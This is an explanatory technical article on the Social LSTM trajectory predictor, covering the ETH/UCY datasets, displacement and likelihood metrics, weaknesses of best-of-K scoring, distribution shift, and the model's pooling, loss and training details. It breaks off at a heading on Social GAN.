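# Social LSTM trajectory prediction and its failures on unseen maps and noisy inputs

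## The prediction task, the data and the error measures

Trajectory prediction means estimating where the people or vehicles in a scene will be over the next few seconds from their recent positions. Researchers call each person or vehicle an agent, and its positions at regular time steps a trajectory. Early methods relied on hand-written rules. The social force model of 1995 treats a pedestrian as a particle attracted to a goal and repelled by obstacles. In 2016, *Social LSTM*, by Alahi, Goel and colleagues, replaced such rules with a neural network that learns from recorded trajectories how people move and adjust to one another. The model, also called Social LSTM, became the starting point for many later predictors.

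Social LSTM takes only the positions of the people in the scene as input, without a map, camera image or outline of walls or kerbs. Alahi and colleagues left the use of the scene image to future work. A new map can therefore worsen the model's predictions only indirectly, through differences in how people move there or in the coordinates used for their positions. Later models do take a map as input, so they can also fail in other ways.

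### The task

A dataset might record six pedestrians on a street from above, giving each person's x and y position in metres every 0.4 seconds. The model receives eight positions per person (3.2 seconds) and has to predict the next twelve (4.8 seconds). Someone walking at 1.25 metres per second covers 6 metres in those 4.8 seconds, enough to cross a narrow street.

A self-driving car has to start braking before a pedestrian reaches its lane, and a delivery robot has to choose a gap in a crowd before the gap closes. Both need to predict where people will be. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins et al., 2025) lists these two uses first among seven, which also include crowd monitoring and the planning of buildings.

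A single predicted path is a poor guide for a car that must avoid pedestrians. If half of the people who reach a fork turn left and half turn right, a model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting a path between the branches, where nobody walks. *OpenTraj* (Amirian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes this averaging as typical of single-path methods at crossroads. A single path also leaves out rare events. If one pedestrian in ten steps off the kerb at a certain spot, the most likely path stays on the pavement, but the car must also allow for the one who steps off. A probability distribution over future positions can include both possibilities, though it is useful only if the probabilities are roughly right.

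### Recurrent networks and LSTMs

A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step, it combines the new item with the hidden state, a vector of numbers that stores information about the earlier items, to compute a new hidden state. It uses the same learned weights at every step, so it can handle sequences of any length. After the network has processed eight positions of a pedestrian, the hidden state might encode her speed, her heading and the start of a turn, although the network isn't explicitly programmed to store those quantities.

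A plain recurrent network rewrites its whole hidden state at every step, and older information tends to fade. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second store with learned gates. The gates are sets of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much the network passes on. This lets an LSTM keep information for many steps and discard it when the input changes.

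Social LSTM runs one LSTM for each person in view. The LSTMs share the same learned weights, but each has its own hidden state. Nearby LSTMs also exchange hidden states, and the next section explains this exchange along with the training. After the eight observed positions, the model uses each position it predicts as input for the next step. This process is called a rollout, and because of it an error in the first prediction also affects the second.

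### The recordings

Most of the pedestrian evidence comes from two small collections of video, ETH and UCY. Pellegrini, Ess and colleagues (2009) made the ETH recordings for work on tracking people in video, in *You'll Never Walk Alone*. *Crowds by example* (Lerner, Chrysanthou and Lischinski, 2007) used tracked video of real crowds, the source of the UCY recordings, to make simulated crowds behave more naturally. Neither group set out to test generalisation. The cameras looked down from a height, and people marked the positions by hand, at 2.5 frames per second for ETH (*Tractable Approximation of Labeled Multi-Object Posterior Densities*, 2025).

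Researchers split the data into five scenes. The counts, durations and places in the table come from Amirian and colleagues. The crowd densities come from Finet and colleagues, who give none for Hotel. The last column shows average movement per time step divided by the value for Hotel, based on figures in *From Recognition to Prediction* (2020).

| Scene | Place | Pedestrians | Minutes | People per m² | Movement per step (Hotel = 1) |
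|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | university entrance | 360 | 13 | 0.148 | 2.6 |
| Hotel | urban street | 390 | 12 | – | 1.0 |
| Zara 1 | urban street | 489 with Zara 2 | 18 with Zara 2 | 0.206 | 2.2 |
| Zara 2 | urban street | see Zara 1 | see Zara 1 | 0.267 | 1.2 |
| Univ | university campus | 967 | 11.5 | 0.391 | 1.4 |

That makes 2,206 people in under an hour of video, though counts vary between papers. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) reports 1,950. Researchers get many more test cases by sliding a 20-step window along each trajectory, one step at a time, but neighbouring windows share most of their positions. The sample for questions about new places is smaller still, with only five scenes, two of which (Zara 1 and Zara 2) share a name.

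Most of the paths in ETH and UCY are also nearly straight. Amirian and colleagues compared the straight-line distance between the ends of each short trajectory with the length of the path walked, and the two tend to be close. This favours a very simple alternative to the neural networks, the constant velocity model, which repeats an agent's last observed displacement at every future step. It needs no training and uses no information about other people.

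Several later tests use vehicles instead. Three collections matter here:

- NGSIM holds vehicle trajectories from video that the US Federal Highway Administration's programme of that name shot above American roads, mostly highways.
- Argoverse 1, from the self-driving company Argo AI, holds tracks of road users in Miami and Pittsburgh with lane maps, and asks for 3 seconds of future from 2 seconds of past.
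- Argoverse 2, its successor, covers six US cities and asks for 6 seconds from 5.

### Displacement errors

The usual scores measure distance from the truth. Write $y_t$ for the true position at future step $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ for the predicted one and $T$ for the number of predicted steps. The average displacement error and the final displacement error of one prediction are

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}_T - y_T\rVert .$$

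Both are in metres, and papers report their mean over all test cases.

For example, a pedestrian walks straight ahead through the points (0.5, 0), (1.0, 0) and (1.5, 0). The model predicts (0.5, 0.1), (1.0, 0.3) and (1.1, 0.3), a path on which she drifts to the side and then almost stops. The predicted points are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres from the true ones. The ADE is the mean of these distances, 0.3 metres, and the FDE is the last distance, 0.5 metres.

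In the original Social LSTM paper, Alahi and colleagues describe their average displacement error as a "mean square error", whereas Schöller and colleagues average the plain distances. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) confirms that both conventions are in use. In the example above, averaging the squared distances would give about 0.12 square metres instead of 0.3 metres. An ADE from the original paper therefore can't safely be compared with a later one unless someone has recomputed it.

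Many newer models draw several candidate trajectories from their distribution. These are commonly scored by best-of-K, which compares K candidates with the true trajectory and keeps only the smallest error, giving minADE and minFDE. Finet and colleagues name 3, 5, 10 and 20 as typical values of K. Benchmarks differ in how they select the candidate used for minADE. Under the ordinary definition, used in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026), minADE is the lowest average error among the candidates. Under the Argoverse rule, as *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes it, minADE is the average error of whichever of six candidates has the best endpoint. *LANet* (2025) applies the same endpoint rule on Argoverse 2. Suppose one candidate has errors of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 metres at three successive time steps, and another has errors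 of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres. The minADE is 0.2 metres under the ordinary definition and 0.4 metres under the Argoverse rule.

### What best-of-K scoring leaves out

Schöller and colleagues demonstrated the weakness with the constant velocity model. They turned its predicted direction by a random angle with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, drew 20 such paths for each pedestrian and kept the best. The average ADE over the five scenes fell from 0.39 to 0.28 metres, and the average FDE from 0.83 to 0.56 metres. Social GAN, a well-known neural model that they scored the same way, had higher average errors of 0.32 and 0.60 metres.

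This procedure adds no knowledge about the pedestrian. A turn of 25 degrees moves the end of a 6-metre walk by about 2.6 metres, so many of the 20 paths are poor, but they don't raise the error because the score counts only the best path. *Social-Implicit* (2022) makes the general point that best-of-K errors are insensitive to the shape of the predicted distribution. Finet and colleagues add that a model can reach deceptively low errors by drawing more samples. A car must act before the pedestrian's actual path is known, so it can't tell which of its 20 forecasts is the best, and the other 19 may make it brake unnecessarily.

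The scoring can also hide inconsistencies between the paths predicted for different people. Suppose Ann and Ben walk towards each other in a corridor, and in reality Ann passes on the north side and Ben on the south. The model samples two futures. Both people keep to the north in the first and to the south in the second, so they collide in each. If the evaluator picks the best candidate for each person separately, it takes Ann's path from the first future and Ben's from the second, and both errors are zero even though the model never predicted that they would pass safely.

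*Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) lists several papers that question best-of-K scoring, but keeps it to allow comparison with standard datasets. Most papers make the same compromise. A low minADE in a new scene shows that at least one candidate came close, which is weak evidence that a planner could have used the forecast.

### Collisions, roads and likelihood

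Two other measures check whether predictions are physically sensible. The collision rate is the share of test cases in which two predicted trajectories come closer than a set distance. Some authors use a finer count, such as the formula from Finet and colleagues, which divides the number of collisions by the number of agent pairs times the number of time steps. Ten people and twelve steps give 45 pairs and 540 possible collisions. One collision at one step is then a rate of about 0.2%, although the first definition would count the whole test case as a collision.

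The off-road rate is the share of predictions that leave the drivable area, so it requires a map that marks the edges of that area. The unit varies here too. If one of six predicted trajectories leaves the road for the last three of its 30 steps, the rate is 17% of trajectories, 1.7% of positions or 100% of scenarios. Rates from two papers are comparable only if both use the same unit. Neither measure tests accuracy, so a model that predicts that every car will stay where it is would score well on both.

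Negative log-likelihood (NLL) comes closest to evaluating the full predicted distribution. It is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the true position, so lower is better. Spreading probability too thinly raises NLL, and concentrating it in the wrong place raises NLL much more. Social LSTM is trained to minimize NLL. For models that only produce samples, *The Trajectron* (2018) estimates NLL by drawing 2,000 trajectories, fitting a smooth density to them and evaluating that density at the true position.

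### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For trajectory predictors, it helps to separate three kinds, because each worsens predictions in a different way.

A new scene has a different layout, so people take different routes. Schöller and colleagues describe two ways this affects a network that has no map. First, the network can learn to associate particular coordinates with particular movements. If the training scene had a doorway near x = 3, the network may predict a turn there in a new scene where x = 3 is open pavement. Second, even a network that sees only displacements can learn the usual direction of travel, which may differ in the new scene. For example, most trajectories in Hotel run vertically in the recorded coordinates, while most in the other four scenes run horizontally.

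**A new population or new behaviour** can change how people move even on the same ground. The crowd may be denser, commuters may hurry where shoppers strolled, or drivers may have other customs. Finet and colleagues point out that people also walk differently near a robot, in ways that depend on its appearance and behaviour, and that a recording can cover this case only if there is a robot in the scene.

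The positions may come from a different instrument even when the people and the place are both familiar. Hand-marked video gives clean, complete tracks. A robot's sensors lose people behind obstacles, miss detections, swap identities and shake with the robot's motion, as Finet and colleagues describe. Even a change of sampling rate can matter. At 1.25 metres per second, a pedestrian moves 0.5 metres in 0.4 seconds and 0.125 metres in 0.1 seconds. If a network trained on the longer step receives the shorter one without correction, an ordinary walker appears to be barely moving.

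Real deployments usually mix all three, and so do some tests. The standard ETH and UCY benchmark trains a model on four scenes and tests it on the fifth. When Hotel is the test scene, the layout and prevailing direction change, and people move less than half as far per step as in ETH or Zara 1. An analyst cannot tell from a high error on Hotel alone which of these differences caused it. The measurement process hardly changes, since all five scenes come from elevated cameras and hand annotation, so a good result on this benchmark is not evidence of how a model performs with noisy sensors.

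## How Social LSTM is built and trained

Social LSTM repeats one calculation for every person at every time step. It turns the person's position into a longer list of numbers, adds up the hidden states of the people nearby, compresses the result, updates the person's LSTM and predicts their next position. Alahi and colleagues adapted this design from a network for handwriting. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Graves trained an LSTM to predict where the tip of a pen would move next, one point at a time. That network treated each line of handwriting as a separate sequence. Alahi and colleagues connected the sequences because pedestrians react to each other.

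### Embedding the position

Write $i$ for the person whose movement the model predicts, $j$ for a neighbour and $t$ for the time step. The calculation starts with

$$e_i^t = \phi(x_i^t, y_i^t; W_e).$$

Here $x_i^t$ and $y_i^t$ are the person's coordinates, and $W_e$ is a set of learned weights. The function $\phi$ multiplies its input by the weights and replaces every negative result with zero (ReLU). The output $e_i^t$ is an embedding, a vector of 64 numbers. It contains no more information than the two coordinates, but it helps the rest of the network respond differently in different places. For example, one of the 64 numbers might be positive wherever $x$ is above 3 metres and zero everywhere else.

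Social LSTM receives absolute coordinates as input, so it can learn to associate a habit with a location even without a map. Graves's network received the offset of the pen from its previous point, so the same stroke gave the same input anywhere on the whiteboard. In *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi (2020) rebuilt Social LSTM with velocities as input, on the grounds that velocities help the network to generalise.

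### Pooling the neighbours

The number of neighbours changes all the time, but a neural network layer needs an input of fixed size. Social LSTM solves this with a square grid centred on person $i$. Each cell of the grid holds the sum of the hidden states of the people standing in it:

$$H_i^t(m,n,:) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \mathbf{1}_{mn}\left[x_j^t - x_i^t,\; y_j^t - y_i^t\right] h_j^{t-1}.$$

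The symbols have these meanings:

- $H_i^t$ is the social tensor, a block of numbers with $N_o$ rows, $N_o$ columns and $D$ numbers in each cell. $N_o$ sets the size of the grid, and $D$ is the length of a hidden state.
- $(m,n)$ identifies a cell, and the colon stands for all $D$ numbers in it.
- $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of person $i$'s neighbours.
- $\mathbf{1}_{mn}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the neighbour's offset from person $i$ falls in cell $(m,n)$, and 0 otherwise.
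- $h_j^{t-1}$ is the neighbour's hidden state from the previous step.

The positions come from step $t$, but the hidden states come from step $t-1$ because all the LSTMs update at the same time and the new hidden states don't exist yet. Information therefore takes one step, or 0.4 seconds, to pass from one person's network to another's.

The grid also keeps the orientation of the recorded coordinates and doesn't turn with the person. An oncoming neighbour is in a cell to the right of the centre for someone walking along the x axis, but in a cell above the centre for someone walking along the y axis, and the two cells have different weights. The network therefore has to learn how people give way separately for each direction of travel. If nearly everyone in the training scenes walks horizontally, the weights for vertical encounters are trained on few examples.

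### What the sum loses

This example uses a grid of four by four cells, each 1 metre wide, and hidden states of two numbers instead of 128. Person $i$ has three neighbours.

| Neighbour | Offset from person $i$ (m) | Cell | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 1.2) | x from 0 to 1, y from 1 to 2 | (0.9, −0.2) |
| B | (0.8, 1.7) | x from 0 to 1, y from 1 to 2 | (−0.5, 0.6) |
| C | (−1.4, −0.5) | x from −2 to −1, y from −1 to 0 | (0.1, 0.4) |

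A and B share a cell, which receives (0.9, −0.2) + (−0.5, 0.6) = (0.4, 0.4). C's cell receives (0.1, 0.4), and the other 14 cells contain zeros. A fourth person 3 metres away would be outside the grid and have no effect.

The network can't recover the two hidden states from (0.4, 0.4) alone, because one person with that hidden state or two people with (0.2, 0.2) each would produce the same cell. If the first number is positive for people who approach and negative for people who move away, A's and B's first numbers largely cancel, although A is still approaching. If B's hidden state were (−0.9, 0.2), the sum would be exactly zero and the cell would look empty. An exact cancellation is unlikely with 128 numbers per hidden state, but the hidden states still mix somewhat whenever two people share a cell.

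The tensor also loses each neighbour's exact position within a cell. A could move 0.6 metres to the right without changing the tensor, while C would change it by moving 0.5 metres up into the next cell. Smaller cells preserve more detail about position, but they make the tensor larger and a small measurement error more likely to put a neighbour in the wrong cell.

The equation for the pooling step from Alahi and colleagues is a sum, and so is the calculation in *model.py*, part of a public version of Social LSTM for the PyTorch software library. *Multi Agent Tensor Fusion for Contextual Trajectory Prediction* (2019) instead describes the step as max pooling, which keeps the largest value at each place in the vector and would give (0.9, 0.6) for A and B.

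### The occupancy-map version

Alahi and colleagues also tested a simpler model, O-LSTM, that pools only the positions of the neighbours. It replaces the social tensor with an occupancy map,

$$O_i^t(m,n) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \mathbf{1}_{mn}\left[x_j^t - x_i^t,\; y_j^t - y_i^t\right],$$

which counts the people in each cell. In the example, the cell with A and B contains a 2, C's cell contains a 1 and the rest contain zeros. The count shows that two people share the cell, which the sum of hidden states doesn't. However, it gives no indication of where they are going. Alahi and colleagues argue that O-LSTM can move a path aside to avoid an immediate collision but can't change it smoothly to avoid a later one.

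Kothari and colleagues tested this difference in simulated crowds by changing only how the model combined information about neighbours. The predicted paths of the main pedestrian and the neighbours collided in 19.0% of cases without pooling, 11.7% with the occupancy map and 2.2% with social pooling. That supports the argument for pooling hidden states, at least among paths from the same model. The main pedestrian's predicted path collided with the neighbours' true paths in 7.1%, 4.9% and 4.6% of cases, respectively. Social pooling made the forecasts much more consistent with each other, but it was barely better than the occupancy map at avoiding the places where the neighbours actually went.

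### Updating the LSTM

The social tensor is too large to pass directly to the LSTM, so another layer compresses it:

$$a_i^t = \phi(H_i^t; W_a),$$

where $W_a$ is a second set of learned weights and $a_i^t$ is the embedding of the neighbourhood. The LSTM then combines both embeddings with its previous hidden state:

$$h_i^t = \mathrm{LSTM}(h_i^{t-1}, e_i^t, a_i^t; W_l).$$

$W_l$ stands for all the weights inside the LSTM. In the standard form of an LSTM, this line is short for

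$$c_i^t = f \odot c_i^{t-1} + g \odot \tilde{c}, \qquad h_i^t = o \odot \tanh(c_i^t).$$

The vector $c_i^t$ is the LSTM's cell state, which it stores alongside the hidden state, and $\tilde{c}$ is the new content it could add. The gates $f$, $g$ and $o$ control how much old content the cell state keeps, how much new content it adds and how much it passes to the hidden state. The network calculates the gates and $\tilde{c}$ from $e_i^t$, $a_i^t$ and $h_i^{t-1}$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Every number in a hidden state lies between −1 and 1 because it is a gate value between 0 and 1 multiplied by a tanh value between −1 and 1.

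Each person's new hidden state contains information about their neighbours as well as themselves, and at the next step it enters the neighbours' social tensors. Information can therefore travel through a crowd, even between people too far apart to appear in each other's grids.

### From the hidden state to a forecast

A last layer, with the learned weights $W_p$, turns the 128 numbers of the hidden state into five:

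$$(r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4, r_5) = W_p h_i^t.$$

Social LSTM predicts the position at step $t+1$ as a bivariate Gaussian, a bell-shaped probability distribution over the ground. The means $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ give its center, the standard deviations $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ give its width in each direction, and a nonzero correlation $\rho$ tilts it relative to the axes. If someone is walking diagonally and only her speed is uncertain, going further than expected in $x$ means going further in $y$ too, so the correlation is positive and the distribution is long and narrow along her path.

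A linear layer can output any number, but a standard deviation has to be positive and a correlation has to lie between −1 and 1. Graves solved this by transforming the raw outputs:

$$\mu_x = r_1, \quad \mu_y = r_2, \quad \sigma_x = \exp(r_3), \quad \sigma_y = \exp(r_4), \quad \rho = \tanh(r_5).$$

The exponential keeps each standard deviation positive. For example, a raw output of −1.2 gives a standard deviation of 0.30 metres. Tanh keeps the correlation between −1 and 1. Alahi and colleagues include only the linear layer in their equation and refer to Graves for the Gaussian. The public code applies both functions in *helper.py*.

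### The loss

The negative log-likelihood that Social LSTM minimises depends on the density of the Gaussian at the true position $(x, y)$:

$$\mathcal{N}(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} \exp\left[-\frac{Z}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right],$$

$$Z = \frac{(x-\mu_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y-\mu_y)^2}{\sigma_y^2} - \frac{2\rho(x-\mu_x)(y-\mu_y)}{\sigma_x\sigma_y}.$$

$Z$ measures the error in units of the stated spread. Taking minus the logarithm and adding up the predicted steps gives the loss for person $i$:

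$$L_i = \sum_{t=T_{obs}+1}^{T_{pred}} \left[\log\left(2\pi\sigma_x\sigma_y\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\right) + \frac{Z}{2(1-\rho^2)}\right].$$

Here, the last observed step $T_{obs}$ is 8 and the last predicted step $T_{pred}$ is 20. Every quantity inside the brackets is for person $i$ at step $t$. The first term grows with the predicted spread, so a vague forecast raises the loss even if its mean is right. The second term grows with the error, and faster when the predicted spread is small.

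Suppose both standard deviations are 0.3 metres, the correlation is zero and the true position is 0.3 metres from the mean along the x axis. Then $Z = 0.3^2/0.3^2 = 1$, and the loss for this step is

$$\log(2\pi \times 0.3 \times 0.3) + \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.57 + 0.50 = -0.07.$$

The loss can be negative because it is minus the logarithm of a probability density, which, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1. Here the density is about 1.07 per square metre at the true position, while the probability that the person is within a 10 by 10 centimetre square around that point is only about 1%. With the same forecast measured in centimetres, the density is 10,000 times smaller and the loss is about 9.14. NLL values are therefore comparable only if they use the same units.

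Graves's results show that this loss and the distance errors can also rank models differently. His three-layer network had a lower loss than his single-layer network, by an average of 15.3 per line of handwriting, but a slightly higher squared error, at 0.41 against 0.40.

### How training changes the mean and the spread

To improve the forecasts, training calculates the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change if each output changed slightly. It then adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Graves derived the gradients for his model. With zero correlation and one Gaussian, they reduce to

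$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu_x} = -\frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_3} = 1 - \frac{(x-\mu_x)^2}{\sigma_x^2}.$$

The gradient for the mean always moves it towards the true position. In the example, the gradient's size is $0.3/0.09$, or about 3.3. If the predicted spread were 1 metre, the same error would give a gradient of only 0.3. Dividing by $\sigma_x^2$ makes the correction to the mean stronger when the predicted spread is small.

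The gradient for the spread widens the Gaussian when the error is larger than the standard deviation and narrows it when the error is smaller. In the example, the error along the x axis equals the standard deviation, so $\sigma_x$ does not change. The error along the y axis is zero, so $\sigma_y$ shrinks. Over many similar cases, the spread settles at the typical size of the errors in the training data. The training loss does not measure how large the errors will be in a new place, where a spread that is too small can make the loss very high.

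The same division can make training unstable, because a tiny standard deviation produces a huge gradient. Graves limited the gradients of the outputs to between −100 and 100 and found this vital for numerical stability. Alahi and colleagues don't mention such a limit. The public code places a floor of $10^{-20}$ under the density, which caps the loss at about 46 per position. The floor prevents infinite values, but the gradient is zero when the density falls below it. With standard deviations of 0.3 metres, this happens for any error above about 2.9 metres, so the network learns nothing from such errors.

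### One Gaussian cannot represent "left or right"

A Gaussian has a single peak. Suppose a pedestrian at a fork is equally likely to turn 45 degrees left or right. If she walks at 1.25 metres per second, her next position will be about 0.35 metres to one side, with a scatter of perhaps 0.1 metres. The best-fitting Gaussian is centred between the two branches and has a sideways standard deviation of 0.36 metres. It gives the empty ground between the branches about 1.6 times the density it gives either branch.

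A forecast with two Gaussians, one per branch, would fit much better, with an average loss in the sideways direction of −0.19, compared with 0.41 for the single Gaussian. Graves's handwriting network could make such a forecast because it combined 20 weighted Gaussians at every step, which took 120 numbers. Alahi and colleagues kept a single Gaussian, described by five numbers. *Social GAN* (2018) makes the same point about human movement, using the example of two pedestrians who can avoid each other in many different ways.

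Predicting step by step partly avoids the limit of a single Gaussian. If the program draws each position at random from the Gaussian, an early draw might fall slightly to the left, and the network, given that position as input, may keep predicting positions to the left. Another run may start to the right and continue that way, so many runs could form two separate groups of paths. If the program always uses the mean instead, it produces only one path, which runs between the branches at a symmetrical fork.

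Alahi and colleagues write the predicted position as a draw from the Gaussian, and the public code also samples it at random. But they don't state whether they scored a single sampled trajectory, an average of several, or the sequence of Gaussian means. The choice affects the published errors because a single random draw is usually further from the truth than the mean.

### Training all the networks together

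In an ordinary LSTM, the loss for one sequence depends only on that sequence. With social pooling, the loss for person $i$ also depends on the neighbours' tracks, because their hidden states feed into $i$'s forecast. If $i$ stepped aside for person $j$, part of the evidence for that movement was in $j$'s track, and $j$'s LSTM has to store it in a form that is useful for forecasting $i$'s path.

Back-propagation makes this possible by tracing the loss backwards through the calculation to find how much each part contributed. The loss for person $i$ is traced to $h_i^t$, then to the embedding $a_i^t$, the social tensor and finally the neighbours' hidden states $h_j^{t-1}$. Each cell of the tensor is a sum of hidden states, so every hidden state in a cell receives the same gradient from it. In the pooling example, A and B would receive identical corrections from person $i$'s loss, even if only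 A had caused the change in $i$'s path.

Alahi, Ramanathan and colleagues explain the training procedure more fully in a 2017 book chapter, *Learning to predict human behaviour in crowded scenes*, than in the original paper. At each time step, they evaluate the LSTMs of everyone in the scene together with the pooling layer. They then minimise the sum of the individual losses, $L = \sum_i L_i$. For 30 people and 12 predicted steps, that is 360 terms. All the LSTMs share the same weights, so every term contributes to the same update.

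This approach needs more memory as the crowd grows, because the program has to store the calculation for the whole scene. O-LSTM does not connect people's gradients, since its grid contains only counts. Kothari and colleagues calculated the loss for only one main pedestrian per scene and reported that this helped the model learn interactions. Many of the other people in a scene may be walking straight, and their losses can outweigh those of the few who react to someone.

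### The rollout

During the rollout, the predicted positions from step 9 onwards replace the true ones, both in the coordinates that enter the embedding and in the offsets that assign each neighbour to a grid cell.

Errors can therefore build on each other. Suppose a pedestrian walks straight ahead at 0.5 metres per step, and the network has learned to repeat the latest displacement. Its first prediction is 0.05 metres too far left. The latest displacement now includes that drift, so even without new errors, the second prediction is 0.10 metres off and the twelfth is 0.60 metres off. If the network also adds a new error of 0.05 metres to the left at every step, the drift grows, and the twelfth prediction is 3.9 metres off. With true positions as input, the same new error at every step would leave each prediction only 0.05 metres off.

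A trained network might do better than this simple rule, for example by averaging the direction of the last few steps. New errors in varying directions would also partly cancel. But the example shows why a model with small errors one step ahead can still predict poorly 4.8 seconds ahead.

Pooling lets the errors spread to other people. Suppose Petra, Quinn and Rosa stand in a row. Quinn is in both of the other women's grids, but Petra and Rosa are too far apart to be in each other's. At step 9, a small error in Petra's predicted position puts her in the wrong cell of Quinn's grid. This changes Quinn's hidden state at step 9 and her predicted position at step 10. Rosa's network then receives Quinn's altered hidden state, which changes Rosa's predicted position at step 11. Petra's error reaches Rosa within two steps, or 0.8 seconds, even though Quinn's and Rosa's recorded tracks were perfect.

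Petra's error would spread even if she stayed in the right cell. The wrong position enters her LSTM at step 9, and Quinn's network receives the result at step 10, only one step later than if Petra were in the wrong cell. In a dense crowd, where most people have several neighbours, an error can reach many people before the forecast ends.

The model also can't account for people who enter the scene during the forecast. It hasn't observed them, so they are missing from everyone's grid. A pedestrian may step aside for a newcomer, but the model has no information with which to predict that movement.

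### True or predicted positions during training

During training, a model's inputs can be the true positions throughout or its own predictions. Using the true positions is called teacher forcing. It makes training easier because an early mistake doesn't spoil the later steps. However, the network isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, which matters in the rollout, where it predicts from its own earlier outputs.

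Alahi and colleagues don't state directly whether they trained on true or predicted positions. They describe replacing true positions with predicted ones only at test time, which suggests that training used true positions. The public PyTorch code is consistent with this. Its training pass in *model.py* receives the positions for a whole sequence, along with precomputed grids that assign neighbours to cells. It processes the sequence one frame at a time and stores the five output numbers for each person, but it never uses an output to replace a later position or rebuild a grid. Every training step therefore uses true positions when the program supplies a recorded sequence.

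This describes a public PyTorch version, which may differ from the original program that Alahi and colleagues wrote with Theano, an older software library. The PyTorch version also calculates the loss differently from the paper. Its *helper.py* averages the loss over all frames, including the observed ones, whereas the paper sums it over only the predicted steps.

The validation function used while training the PyTorch model has a more serious problem. It feeds in the true position at every step, so it doesn't test the rollout. It also compares each output with the position the network has just received, even though it stores a random sample from that output as the prediction for the next step. A network could therefore score well by copying its input, and choosing a model version by this score may select a poor forecaster. A user raised the difference between the training and validation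 losses on the project's *Issues* page in February 2022.

Scheduled sampling is one remedy for the gap between training and use. Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* explains that training starts with true inputs, then randomly replaces them with the model's own outputs more and more often. The network gradually adapts to imperfect inputs. Alahi and colleagues don't describe any such method.

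Teacher forcing also affects what the predicted spread means. The network learns how large its errors are one step ahead when the previous positions are correct. During a rollout, its inputs don't include the uncertainty of the latest position, so the Gaussian at step 20 describes the uncertainty of a single step from an assumed position at step 19. Estimating the uncertainty over the full 4.8 seconds requires sampling many rollouts and measuring how far they spread.

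### Settings

Alahi and colleagues used 64 numbers for the position embedding and 128 for the hidden state. They trained the model on a single graphics processor, using RMSprop with a learning rate of 0.003. RMSprop divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so weights with large and small gradients change at a similar pace. The learning rate sets how far the weights move in each update.

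The researchers chose these settings using simulated crowds. They generated hundreds of scenes with the social force model, averaging about 30 people per frame, and compared settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. This kept the choice of settings separate from the real test scenes. But the simulated pedestrians followed the kind of hand-written rules that Social LSTM was meant to replace, so the settings that suit them may not be the best for real people.

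Later researchers often use Kothari and colleagues' version of Social LSTM, which is part of their TrajNet++ benchmark, a collection of scenes chosen because people interact in them. This version shares the original's basic design but differs in ways that could affect how it performs in new places.

| Setting | Original version (2016) | TrajNet++ version (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | coordinates | velocity |
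| Embedding of the input | 64 numbers | 64 numbers |
| Embedding of the neighbourhood | not stated | 256 numbers |
| Hidden state | 128 numbers | 128 numbers |
| Grid | size 32, with 8 × 8 windows | 16 × 16 cells of 0.6 m |
| Training method and learning rate | RMSprop, 0.003 | Adam, 0.001 |
| People included in the loss | everyone | one main pedestrian per scene |

Adam is a training method related to RMSprop. The newer grid covers a square 9.6 metres wide. The project's code page, *PyTorch implementation of Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds*, gives a command for training Social LSTM that also uses 16 cells per side but compresses the social tensor with two layers instead of one.

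### What the original paper leaves unclear

The size of the original grid is uncertain. Alahi and colleagues set "the spatial pooling size" $N_o$ to 32 and use an 8 by 8 sum pooling window without overlaps, but they don't give the unit or the width of a cell in metres. The 2017 chapter repeats the sentence without explanation. At least three readings are possible, and they lead to very different networks. The weights in the last column are based on a neighbourhood embedding of 64 numbers, since the public code uses the same size for both embeddings.

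| Reading | Cells | Numbers in the social tensor | Weights in $W_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 cells, as in the equation | 1,024 | 131,072 | 8,388,608 |
| 32 × 32 cells, merged in blocks of 8 × 8 | 16 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| An area 32 units wide, divided into 8 × 8 cells | 64 | 8,192 | 524,288 |

The number and size of the cells matter for generalisation. With 16 large cells, people often share a cell, and the sum mixes their hidden states. With 1,024 small cells, most cells are usually empty, and the network has to learn over eight million weights from recordings of fewer than 2,300 people. Anyone rebuilding the model from the paper has to choose between these designs, and that choice might explain a difference in results.

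The paper also claims that the pooling layer "does not introduce any additional parameters". The sum itself has no learned weights, but the embedding after it needs $W_a$, which an LSTM without pooling wouldn't have. Even in the smallest of the three readings, $W_a$ has 131,072 weights, as many as the LSTM has with these settings, excluding constant terms. The paper's loss formula lists only $W_e$, $W_l$ and $W_p$ as the weights to learn, although the network couldn't use the social tensor sensibly without training $W_a$.

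## Later recurrent pooling models and how they take in the map

Most models that build on Social LSTM keep one LSTM per agent but change the pooling, the output or the input. Some still take only tracks as input, while others also take map information. Each change affects what a network can learn about its training scenes and whether that knowledge is useful in other scenes.

### Social GAN

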